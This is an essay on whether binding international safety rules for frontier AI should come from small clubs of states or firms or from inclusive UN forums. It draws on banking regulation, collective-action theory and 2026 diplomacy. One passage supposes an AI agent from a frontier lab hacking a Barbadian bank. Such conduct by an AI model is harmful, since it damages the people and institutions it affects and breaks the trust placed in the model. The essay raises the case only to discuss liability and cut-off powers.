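# Small clubs or inclusive forums for binding frontier AI safety rules

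## What clubs, inclusive forums and binding rules are

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Governments and developers worry that people will misuse them for cyberattacks or for making biological and chemical weapons, and that the systems may come to act in ways their makers cannot control. Safety rules would require the companies that build these models to take precautions, such as letting outside experts test a model, reporting serious incidents, or keeping the ability to shut a model down. Companies sell their models across borders, and a serious failure could do harm far from where it began. Many supporters of safety rules therefore want them to be international, but they disagree about who should write them.

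A government that wants binding rules can put its effort into a small group that might agree soon, or into a forum where every affected country has a seat. It can also begin with the small group and let others in later. Two events in November 2026 illustrate the choice between small and inclusive groups. On 9 November, a few governments and AI companies signed a safety declaration in Paris. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged all member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

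### Clubs and inclusive forums

A club is a small rule-making group whose members choose whom to admit. Its members may be firms, states or both, and what the club can do depends a good deal on who they are.

Firms can make commitments only about their own conduct. In September 2026, several AI company heads convened by US President Donald Trump signed a text that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). An executive who signs such a text can change company practice within days but has no power over a competitor who did not take part.

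States can legislate, though only for companies that operate on their territory or sell into their markets. The best-known club of states is the Group of Seven (G7), a group of seven large industrial democracies. A newer one is Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24 signatories according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

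Mixed clubs seat governments and companies together, as in Paris. The G7 has moved partway toward this. At its June 2026 summit in Évian, France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral AI, among others, to a working lunch with the leaders. Mixed clubs give officials access to people who know how the models work, but they also let companies influence rules that will later constrain them, which is why bank regulators consult banks but do not give them seats.

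An inclusive forum is a rule-making body open to all or nearly all states, such as the United Nations. The UN's main venue for AI is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 member states met with companies, researchers and civil society. So far it has only held discussions, and states would have to assign it or another UN body to draft rules. The General Assembly has mandated only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

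Some groups fall between small clubs and inclusive forums. The Paris signers left their text open to new endorsements, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), so their group is small because few have signed rather than because entry is restricted. China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization had 29 founding signatories in July 2026, too many for a tight club and far too few for a universal body. While such a group stays small, it has most of a club's strengths and weaknesses, whatever its terms of entry.

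### The companies and countries at the frontier

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind). Chinese developers, including Moonshot AI with its Kimi models, make the best models whose weights anyone can download, but trail the American companies by some months. Other firms, such as Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada, also build large models but are further behind.

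The US government has testing agreements with a slightly longer list of companies, all five of them American. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the national standards institute, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. In May 2026 it announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

Computing power is similarly concentrated. The UN's scientific panel on AI, whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise, found that the United States accounts for roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China for roughly 15%. These two governments, neither of which was among the Paris signers, therefore have direct legal reach over most of the frontier.

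### What makes a rule binding

A binding rule is one that those it applies to must follow or face a legal or practical penalty. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) divides bindingness into three properties. Diplomats often use the word "binding" more loosely, as though a text either is binding or is not.

Obligation means that a commitment legally binds states or other actors, so that others can judge their behaviour under the general rules and procedures of international law, and often of domestic law too. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines what it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have authorised a third party, such as a court or agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

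Each property comes in degrees, and each can vary without the others. For convenience Abbott and colleagues also scored them simply as high or low. Some of their examples:

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| US–Soviet arms control treaties; Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | High | High | Low |
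| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Group of Seven | Low | Low | Low |

In 1985 states accepted an ozone treaty that was legally binding but so general that it required little of them. Two years later they added detailed rules in the Montreal Protocol. A weak first agreement can therefore lead to a stronger one, although Abbott and colleagues also point to fields where legalization stayed flat or fell.

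A vaguely worded rule need not be soft if somebody has the authority to decide what it means. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, is imprecise, but Abbott and colleagues rank rules of its type as almost equal to fully legalized ones because courts have worked out their meaning case by case. They call this combination of vague wording and delegated authority a common and effective response to uncertainty. It might suit frontier AI, where a list of required tests could be out of date within a year, but a general duty of care would need a strong inspector to apply it.

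AI policy also has the reverse case, a definite procedure that is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, American developers may give the federal government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order sets up a classified process to decide which models qualify, and it expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing.

Abbott and colleagues deliberately left how demanding a rule is, and whether anyone obeys it, out of their definition of legalization. A non-binding declaration and a treaty can have exactly the same content, so how demanding a rule is doesn't show how legalized it is. They excluded compliance because they wanted to ask whether legalization improves it, and they couldn't test that if compliance were part of the definition.

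Their idea of obligation is also purely legal, which is narrower than "binding" as defined above. A practical penalty can work without a legal duty. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron, in a video message to the Barbados summit, argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to the Paris principles. If large economies did this, a developer that refused to sign would lose customers even though the text has no legal force.

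### How soft law hardens: the 8% capital rule

Soft law consists of agreed international standards that have no legal force until a state writes them into its own law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, use the term more broadly, for any arrangement with reduced obligation, precision or delegation. The narrower sense fits banking, where it is easy to trace how an international standard becomes national law.

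A bank's capital, in its simplest form, is the value of what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs the bank's losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio is capital divided by the bank's assets, usually weighted by risk so that a safe government bond counts for less than a business loan. In July 1988 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a set of rich industrial countries, approved an accord calling for a ratio of at least 8% by the end of 1992. The accord was not a treaty, and courts could not enforce it.

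In early 1989 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank agencies gave the 8% capital minimum legal force in the United States by writing it into their regulations. In 1991 Congress passed a law that tied penalties to capital levels, and the agencies used 8% as one of its thresholds.

The international text sets the 8% minimum, but the penalties for falling below it come from national law. Suppose an American bank has $100 million of loans, all at full risk weight, funded by $92 million of deposits and $8 million of shareholders' money. Its capital ratio is exactly 8%. If borrowers default on $1 million and the bank writes it off, its capital drops to $7 million and its ratio to about 7.1%. American law now classes the bank as "undercapitalized". It normally has 45 days to send its regulator a plan for restoring its capital, it may not pay dividends, and it faces limits on growth. If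 its equity falls to 2% of total assets, regulators must generally close it.

An AI standard could take the same route. A club or a UN body might agree on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and each government would then make the test compulsory for developers under its jurisdiction. The leading developers are American, so the standard would have little legal force over them at home until the US government acted, and the 2026 executive order shows that it prefers voluntary measures.

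### The Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the 8% rule. The Group of Ten governors founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank whose foreign exchange losses had caused trouble in other countries. It meets in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions, according to *Bank regulation and supervision* by Esho, Farag and Reynolds (2025), who work in its secretariat. Many of the newer members joined in 2009. The members are central banks and bank supervisors, and some countries have several; the United States has four. They decide by consensus, without a formal vote, and take major decisions to an oversight body of central bank governors and heads of supervision. Under its charter, the Committee has no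 supranational authority and its decisions have no legal force. No parliament ratified a treaty to create it, and the officials who attend cannot sign away their legislatures' powers, but at home they can use the powers they already hold over banks.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider remit and more political members. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, set it up in April 2009 to replace a smaller forum that the G7 had created ten years earlier. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators from all the G20 members and five other financial centres, including Switzerland and Singapore, as well as the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Basel Committee. The FSB coordinates the bodies that write financial rules, monitors whether governments adopt those rules, and publishes a yearly list of the banks whose failure would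 endanger the world economy. Its plenary also works by consensus, and its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. Members review one another, and a government that does badly is not fined, though it faces embarrassment and may lose investors' trust.

Both bodies are clubs because their members control admission. The Committee's capital standards are highly precise but carry no legal obligation and involve hardly any delegation, so they belong with the technical standards in the table under Abbott and colleagues' three properties.

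### Four tests

The arguments for small clubs and for inclusive forums lead to different predictions about what each can achieve, and four tests check those predictions against evidence.

Strictness is how much a rule requires those it covers to change what they would otherwise do. A minimum capital ratio of 8% changes nothing for a bank that already holds 12%, and a duty to test models changes nothing for a developer that already runs those tests. Judging strictness therefore requires knowing what those covered were doing before the rule, because the length and tone of its text are poor guides.

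Coverage is the share of the dangerous activity that falls under the rule. For banks, that activity is international banking, and for AI it is frontier development. The number of signatories can be a very misleading measure of coverage. A pact between the United States and China alone would cover about 90% of the computing power the UN panel measured, while a pact among the other 191 UN members would cover at most 10%. Gaps in coverage encourage free-riding, in which outsiders benefit from others' restraint without exercising any themselves.

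Compliance means that those subject to a rule do what it requires. It is harder to observe than adoption, because a government can put a rule on its books without enforcing it, which scholars of financial regulation call mock compliance. To detect this, someone must inspect the bank or AI laboratory.

Acceptance is whether those affected by a rule treat it as one they ought to follow, especially if they had no part in writing it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two grounds for acceptance. One is input legitimacy, which a rule has when those affected accept it because they had a say in making it. Guterres appealed to this in Barbados when he insisted that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only body where the whole world is represented. So did the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, who complained that small states "often do not have the opportunity to share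 perspective" on rules that affect them.

Output legitimacy is acceptance of a rule because it works. A club with few members has to rely heavily on it when dealing with outsiders. Esho and colleagues report that virtually all countries with internationally active banks introduced the 1988 accord, far beyond the Committee's membership at the time. This looks like a success of output legitimacy, but adoption alone does not prove it, because a finance ministry may copy a foreign rule either because it thinks the rule is sound or because it fears that its banks will otherwise lose business abroad. A government that acted from fear has less reason to keep the rule once the pressure eases.

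## The case for a small club

Supporters of a small club expect a few parties to agree sooner, and on stricter rules, than a forum of 193 states would. They argue that fewer parties can bargain faster, monitor each other more easily and share secrets more safely, and that states with no frontier AI to regulate could not block an agreement. They accept that most countries would have no say in the rules.

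Political scientists call this approach minilateralism. Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change?*, quotes Miles Kahler's definition of it as a "system of governance through great power collaboration". Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, also described how the United States promoted the opposite ideal after 1945. It supported international bodies that poorer and weaker states could hope to join, because it believed bilateral and discriminatory deals gave the powerful leverage over the weak. A minilateral club offers weaker states less protection from such leverage in return for speed.

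### Bargaining, monitoring and secrecy

Every party added to a negotiation brings circumstances that the text has to accommodate. Six parties form 15 pairs that might want a side deal, and the UN's 193 members form 18,528. Falkner, writing about climate clubs, argues that a few parties can trade concessions across subjects more precisely, and that negotiators have less reason to posture behind closed doors. Allen and Yuen (2026) credit small ad hoc groups with flexibility, speed and a stronger sense of common purpose.

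Supporters often cite the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009. Two weeks of talks among all the parties failed to produce a treaty. Then leaders of the largest emitters, including the United States, China and India, met informally and quickly agreed on a short accord, though it set no strict rule. Falkner doubts that this proves much, because the accord avoided the hardest question, how to divide the cuts in emissions.

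The early General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is a better example for supporters of small clubs. Its 23 founding countries cut tariffs quickly, which Falkner attributes to the gains each member expected from freer trade. A country that cuts emissions, by contrast, pays for a benefit that every country shares. AI safety rules are more like emission cuts than tariff cuts, so a club that wants strict rules may have to offer its members an additional benefit. Small groups also don't necessarily want binding rules. *New Multilateralism* (2021) describes the newer minilateral bodies as often voluntary.

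Critics of the UN climate talks also complain about blocking. They say the talks give too much power to countries with no interest in a workable compromise, so the final text contains only what the least willing will accept. Most UN members have no frontier AI developer, so a strict testing rule would have little direct effect on them, and they could hold out for something else they want, such as access to the technology.

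In one prominent AI case, though, the countries that refused had a great deal to regulate. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the final statement of the 2025 AI Action Summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The Times had earlier reported that the United States demanded the statement not mention existential risk or the United Nations. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, these two countries host most of the leading companies trying to build human-level general AI. A club restricted to states with something to regulate would therefore still have included both.

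Small numbers help more clearly with monitoring. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, starts from the fact that no authority above states can hold them to their promises, so they have to punish cheating themselves. As their number rises, each is more tempted to leave the punishing to others. Frontier AI also has few companies to watch, which Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* makes its development relatively visible to the law without a large increase in what the state can do.

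Secrecy matters because a full report on whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon would be useful to a terrorist, and each additional government that receives it increases the risk of a leak. Ball points out that developers who exchange safety information directly also risk breaking antitrust law, and that a government or another third party would have to act as an intermediary. A club that includes governments can therefore share this information more easily than a club of firms. But a large forum could also preserve secrecy by writing the duty to test and letting only a few inspectors see the results.

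### Why small groups act when large ones do not

If one developer holds back a dangerous model, everybody is safer, including rivals that held nothing back. Economists call this a collective good, meaning a benefit from which nobody in the group can be excluded. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not voluntarily contribute to a collective good, even if they all want it and agree on how to get it, because each member's contribution makes no noticeable difference and each benefits whether or not they contribute. Large groups therefore need coercion or a reward that goes only to those who contribute.

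In a small group, one member may gain enough from a shared good to provide it for everyone. Suppose the good costs C and is worth V to the whole group, and one member receives a fraction F of that value. That member will provide the good alone if F × V is greater than C. As the group grows, F usually shrinks and the condition becomes harder to meet.

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the collective good to provide it alone. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but there are few enough members to notice whether the others are contributing. A "latent" group has too many members even for that. Frontier developers probably form an intermediate group, which Olson thought might or might not obtain the good, but never without some coordination. He also expected small groups to provide too little of the good and to leave a disproportionate share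 of the burden to their largest member, which in frontier AI would be the United States.

Olson drew his evidence from many kinds of group, including labour unions, business partnerships, corporations and committees. He cited John James's finding that, in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that did not averaged 14. This is weak support, because the bank may have made its working committees small on purpose, in which case their size did not cause them to act. The bank's secretary told James that committees should be small when one expects action.

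Laboratory experiments offer a cleaner test, and their results contradict Olson on one point. *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that, when each person's contribution hardly affected the result, large groups of up to 100 people provided a public good as well as small ones did. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) instead let groups set up an institution that could change the rules of the game, for example by penalising those who did not contribute. When they raised the group size from four to eight or twelve, the institutions almost never formed.

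The second experiment is more relevant to binding rules because it tested whether people would agree to be bound. It suggests that even a dozen members may be too many. But its subjects were individuals in a laboratory, while governments have diplomats, years to negotiate and existing organisations to work through.

### The smallest club that pays

Ice hockey players once skated without helmets, although many thought this foolish, because nobody wanted to be at a disadvantage against bareheaded opponents. In secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to Taipei Times (2005), which traces the puzzle to Thomas Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978). Schelling had already worked out the theory in an article, *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), where he asked how many people must restrain themselves for restraint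 to benefit them even if nobody else joins. He called this number k.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six developers are deciding whether to follow a safety rule. A developer that follows it loses 10 through testing and delay, but makes all six safer, which is worth 3 to each of them. A developer that follows the rule alone therefore ends up 7 worse off. If k developers follow it, each of them has a net gain of 3k − 10. Each follower loses 1 when there are three of them and gains 2 when there are four, so a club needs at least four members for them to benefit.

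That calculation leaves out competition. Suppose each developer outside the club also takes business worth 1.5 from every member, because it can release its models sooner. A club of four faces two rivals, so each member loses 3 and its gain of 2 becomes a loss of 1. In a club of five, which faces one rival, each member gains 3.5.

| Developers in the club | Gain per member, no loss to rivals | Gain per member, losing 1.5 to each rival outside | Safety benefit to each outsider |
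|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −14.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | −5.5 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | – |

Outsiders do better than members at every club size. With five members, the sixth developer gets a net benefit of 15 by staying out but would get only 8 by joining. Schelling expected members to resent such free riders but still find the club worthwhile.

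The example also supports keeping a club at its minimum size, which is four in the version without losses to rivals. If a member leaves a club of four, the remaining three lose money, so they have good reason to give up the rule, and the leaver then gets nothing. A member that leaves a club of five can expect the other four to carry on, since they still gain 2 each, and its own gain rises from 5 to 12. The smallest club is therefore the easiest to hold together, provided that its members really would disband if one left. But it is wasteful, because the six developers together gain 32 when four follow the rule and 48 when all six do.

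Schelling used two examples involving ships to show how much a club's success depends on what outsiders can do. Shipowners who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, however many others use the light for free. But whalers who limit their catch won't benefit if enough other ships hunt without limit, however many whalers show restraint. The version with losses to rivals lies between these cases, because the smallest workable club grows by one member for every three developers added to the industry. If each outsider caused every member a loss of more than 5, only a club of all six would benefit its members.

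Outsiders have no reason to join in this example, because joining always leaves a developer at least 7 worse off than staying out. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) studies situations where a coalition does change everyone else's choices, and describes the smallest coalition that can do so. Whether an AI club could do this depends largely on whether it penalises outsiders or rewards those who join.

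### Three proposed clubs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies. He wants national laws to require independent testing of the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Governments could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Coalition members would make these rules compatible, share chips and chipmaking equipment, deny both to adversaries, and organise mutual defence. The coalition would start with ideologically aligned democracies and later admit other countries prepared to meet its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

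The chips are the extra inducement that a climate club lacks. A government that accepts burdensome safety rules gets secure access to a scarce good, much as GATT members got access to each other's markets. The proposal also has a strategic purpose, since Amodei thinks that powerful AI could become the main source of military and economic strength and could make repression permanent. Elsewhere Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and that they will keep their advantage in computing power unless they squander it. Anthropic would also gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Outside the AI labs, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, had already urged the United States to work with its allies to secure a democratic advantage at the frontier.

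Supporters of a US–China agreement fear that the two countries will race each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the two governments that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, while keeping existing safe applications available. Because the two sides do not trust each other, the plan relies on verification. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asks for much less. Before a dialogue between the two governments in September 2026, it urged them to share their concerns about losing control of AI models and to begin discussing how to slow development, but warned against expecting a treaty.

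*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that governments with very different political systems worry about similar dangers. A Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill also use similar thresholds for the models that need extra scrutiny, around 10²⁶ calculations in training, so the two governments have one less thing to negotiate. They would still have to agree on what developers of models above the threshold must do, and the American executive order of June 2026 leaves even testing voluntary.

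Ó hÉigeartaigh proposes a narrower group, limited to security. The United States and the United Kingdom would start it, because their government institutes have the strongest technical expertise. They would test frontier models before release and help companies improve their safeguards, and would later bring in allies with advanced AI industries. Countries on good terms with both China and the West, such as Singapore, could help build a common understanding of the risks. He expects the narrow subject to make it easier for the United States to take part, since it does not require broad regulation across society. Some of that advantage comes from the short agenda, so a larger group with the same agenda would keep that part. GCSP's article also recommends starting with a few catastrophic risks, but its recommendation is for the major powers generally.

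### Whose conduct matters

A small club works only if it contains the parties whose behaviour causes the problem. The journalist Moisés Naím called the right size the "magic number", meaning the fewest countries that can have the largest possible effect. He put it at about 20 for climate change, which would cover 75% to 80% of emissions. According to the UN panel's figures, two countries account for about 90% of the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers. On that measure, the case for a small club is much stronger in AI than in climate policy.

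But those two countries are rivals. Falkner pointed out that a club with all the major powers would have the same conflicts that stalled the larger forum, and that excluding the reluctant powers would make agreement easier but leave the rules affecting less of the problem.

The coalition of democracies takes the second course and tries to make the missing country matter less. Suppose that five of the six hypothetical developers are American and one is Chinese. This is close to the count Amodei gave ChinaTalk in early 2025, when he put three to five American companies and one Chinese company at or near the frontier. The five still gain from following a strict rule as long as each loses less than 5 because of the sixth. Denying chips to the Chinese developer is one way to limit that loss, and how long this works depends on how fast outsiders catch up.

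A US–China club would bring in the sixth developer and raise each member's gain from 3.5 to 8, provided all six comply. If the Chinese developer signed and secretly ignored the rule, the other five would gain only 3.5 or less while believing themselves safer than they were. Beijing faces the same risk from American cheating, so it has no more reason than Washington to take compliance on trust. Falkner notes that major powers have usually resisted strict monitoring in environmental treaties. Arms control is a more hopeful precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted precise, legally binding limits while they were enemies. The two AI clubs also conflict, because a coalition that denies China chips and prepares to defend itself against Chinese AI gives Beijing less reason to open its laboratories to inspectors.

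Which club is better depends partly on the danger. In the worked example, each developer who follows the rule adds the same amount of safety. That assumption is reasonable for accidents, because every careful developer removes one possible source of them, so a coalition of democracies could achieve a good deal without China. It is a poor assumption for terrorism, because a terrorist needs only one sufficiently capable model with weak safeguards. Five careful developers offer little protection if the sixth publishes a model that is nearly as good.

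Leaving China out therefore does the most harm on the subject the narrow security group would take up first, which is also where the powers' interests are closest. Ó hÉigeartaigh observes that China, the United States and the United Kingdom all have far more digital infrastructure to protect than any criminal group does, and thinks cooperation might begin there even while they compete elsewhere.

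All three clubs depend on the United States. The smallest useful club may need four or five developers but only one government, because an American law would bind every leading developer at once. If the US government judged that the safety gained was worth more to it than the business lost to China, it would meet Olson's condition for acting alone. Its order on testing is voluntary, which suggests that it has not made that judgement.

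## The case for an inclusive forum

Supporters of an inclusive forum argue that people who bear a risk should have a say in it, and that governments are less likely to adopt rules they had no part in writing. They also expect a club's members to write rules that suit themselves and to use those rules to stay ahead of the countries left out.

### The club model and its democratic deficit

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye wrote the classic account of clubs in a 2001 essay, reprinted in Keohane's *Power and Governance in a Partially Globalized World* (2002). They described how ministers from a fairly small number of rich countries made the rules of the world economy after 1944. Trade ministers dominated the GATT, finance ministers ran the International Monetary Fund, and central bankers met at the Bank for International Settlements. Each group negotiated in secret and then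 presented legislatures and voters with a finished deal.

This shut out other parts of government as well as the public. Environment and labour officials had no regular part in trade talks, and rarely objected, because they could exclude trade officials from their own. Voters could not see what their negotiators had asked for or given up, so could hardly hold them to account. But secrecy let ministers make package deals that opponents at home struggled to undo. Keohane and Nye judged the model a great success for international cooperation.

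They thought this success was undermining it. As trade grew, more people felt its effects, and developing countries came to resent rules they had not helped to make. A body can also have a broad membership and still run as a club. The World Trade Organization, which succeeded the GATT, had 135 members by its 1999 conference in Seattle, but India's commerce minister complained that only about thirty countries could take part in the consultations there.

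Critics of such bodies speak of a "democratic deficit", meaning that the people who make the rules are too remote from the voters who live under them. Keohane and Nye mainly saw a lack of politicians who could explain an international body's decisions to the public and lose office over them. They did not object to delegation itself, because an American trade negotiator, like the attorney general, answers to a president, who answers to voters. A UN forum would not supply such politicians, since a UN ambassador is no closer to voters than a trade minister is. But it would give the citizens of every country at least one official to represent them, which a club does not.

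### A say for those who bear the risk

António Guterres makes the moral argument in terms of consent. In his speech opening the Global Dialogue in July 2026, published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he described AI as an experiment on our societies "without a plan and without consent". He said most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures.

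In Barbados, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should be able to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. According to allAfrica, she said yes to both and wanted the cut-off to be "a condition of the sale".

The principle behind these remarks is that anyone whose decisions expose others to serious harm owes them some say in those decisions. The limits of this obligation are usually hard to set, because almost every national policy affects somebody abroad. That is largely not a problem for frontier AI, since an engineered pandemic or a system outside human control could reach any country. It is less clear how much say people should have, as consultation gives small states far less influence than a vote, and a vote gives them less than a veto.

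States also represent people imperfectly, and many governments at the UN do not answer to voters. Keohane and Nye called one vote per state undemocratic because, by their estimate, it would give a Maldive Islander 1,000 times the voting power of a Chinese citizen. They did not think one vote per person would work either, because other countries would not accept being continually outvoted by a billion Chinese and a billion Indians.

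A harder objection to an inclusive forum is that people at risk want to be safe as well as heard. If a club could agree on strict testing in one year and the UN needed ten, Barbadians might be better off with the club. The comparison is hypothetical for now, because the United States has not agreed to compulsory testing in a club or at the UN.

### Rules that countries helped to write

One argument for an inclusive forum, often called ownership, is that countries are more likely to adopt rules they helped negotiate. A minister who took part can tell parliament what the country won. If the text arrives finished from abroad, the minister has to defend other people's choices and may prefer not to act on it.

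Participants also bring information. AllAfrica reports from the Barbados summit that AI models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model might pass a safety test that a few laboratories wrote in English but still give dangerous answers in Haitian Creole. Caribbean delegates would be more likely to notice this problem.

These countries' adoption matters less obviously for rules on how companies build frontier models, since American law could reach all the leading developers. A developer might try to escape that law by moving its computing abroad, but it would currently have few places to go. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites UN figures showing that more than 150 countries have no major computing hub for AI. The case for ownership is stronger for rules on how people use the models,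 such as a duty on hospitals and banks to report serious incidents, because only local authorities can enforce those rules.

Countries that resent a club may still accept its rules. In Keohane and Nye's account, developing countries wanted to join the trade club and have more power inside it, not to destroy it. They also led the opposition to admitting non-governmental organisations.

### Rules that suit their authors

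Many developing countries distrust clubs because of their experience with tax and debt. Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations before joining the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. Oweke recalls in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich, produced an international plan for taxing companies. Critics thought it divided taxing rights unfairly, and states are now pursuing a tax convention at the UN instead. Indebted countries have also set up a borrowers' platform to counter a debt system that creditors largely drive.

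In both cases the countries were trying to change existing arrangements, which is slow. Oweke says that states "burned by inequitable structures" see UN governance of AI as a way to prevent a repeat. His account explains their preference well, though he negotiated on their behalf. It also remains to be seen whether a new UN tax convention would be fairer than the OECD's plan.

A club of AI producers could write self-serving rules even if its members acted in good faith. They would naturally focus on the dangers they fear and on precautions their companies can afford. Because they sell models, they would have little reason to propose Mottley's cut-off switch or to make developers pay for damage abroad. They might also choose tests that are too expensive for new competitors. Critics of the Basel Committee have long suspected it of favouring big banks in a similar way.

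Opening the forum to everyone adds other interests without removing these. The Group of 77, the bloc Oweke represented, usually speaks jointly with China. In May it said that all discussions of AI governance must keep "a clear and explicit development orientation" (Group of 77, 2026). Xinhua reports that participants in the Barbados summit proposed shared regional pools of AI processors. These are reasonable requests from countries with very little computing power, but they concern access more than safety, and a forum that must settle both together may take longer over each.

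### Keeping a lead

Even a rule that treats all countries fairly today can help the leading ones keep their lead. Once companies have built their products and inspectors have trained around one country's standard, changing to another is expensive. Countries that arrive later find the main choices already made. Oweke expects that without a central body, states will compete to get others to copy their rules, since each copy would help to make the original state's lead permanent.

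American policy gives this fear some support. A 2025 executive order on AI exports seeks worldwide adoption of American technology, standards and governance models to secure continued American dominance, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries, as buyers, risk entrenching their dependence on foreign AI, including systems trained on their own data.

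However, much of the lead has little to do with rules. Camelli and de Mooij report that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. A seat at the UN would not change that figure, but it might stop governments from adding legal barriers on top of the commercial ones.

An inclusive treaty can preserve a lead as well. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and forbids its other members, nearly every other country, to acquire such weapons. Most governments accepted this inequality because they thought further spread would be worse. If frontier AI is dangerous enough, a safety rule might be partly intended to limit how many countries can build it. The objection to lock-in would then become an argument about what the other countries should receive in return.

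### Who should make the rules, according to governments and the UN

Guterres wants every country to take part. In July 2026, he said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News, 2026). In September, he dismissed voluntary pauses that are isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In November, he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

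The UN chief has not asked for a single world regulator. In Barbados he said national approaches could differ as long as countries used comparable evaluations and common terminology, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

The Group of 77 also wants the work done at the UN. In January 2026 it welcomed the creation of the Global Dialogue "within the United Nations", and by April it was asking for help with travel costs so that developing countries could attend. A country that can't afford to send an official can't take part, even if it formally has a seat. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations. That is a large turnout, given that Camelli and de Mooij count 118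 countries left out of earlier international initiatives on AI governance.

China's government makes many of the same arguments. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology that force countries to take sides, and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, with a stronger voice for developing countries. Xinhua reported his remarks in Chinese in *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

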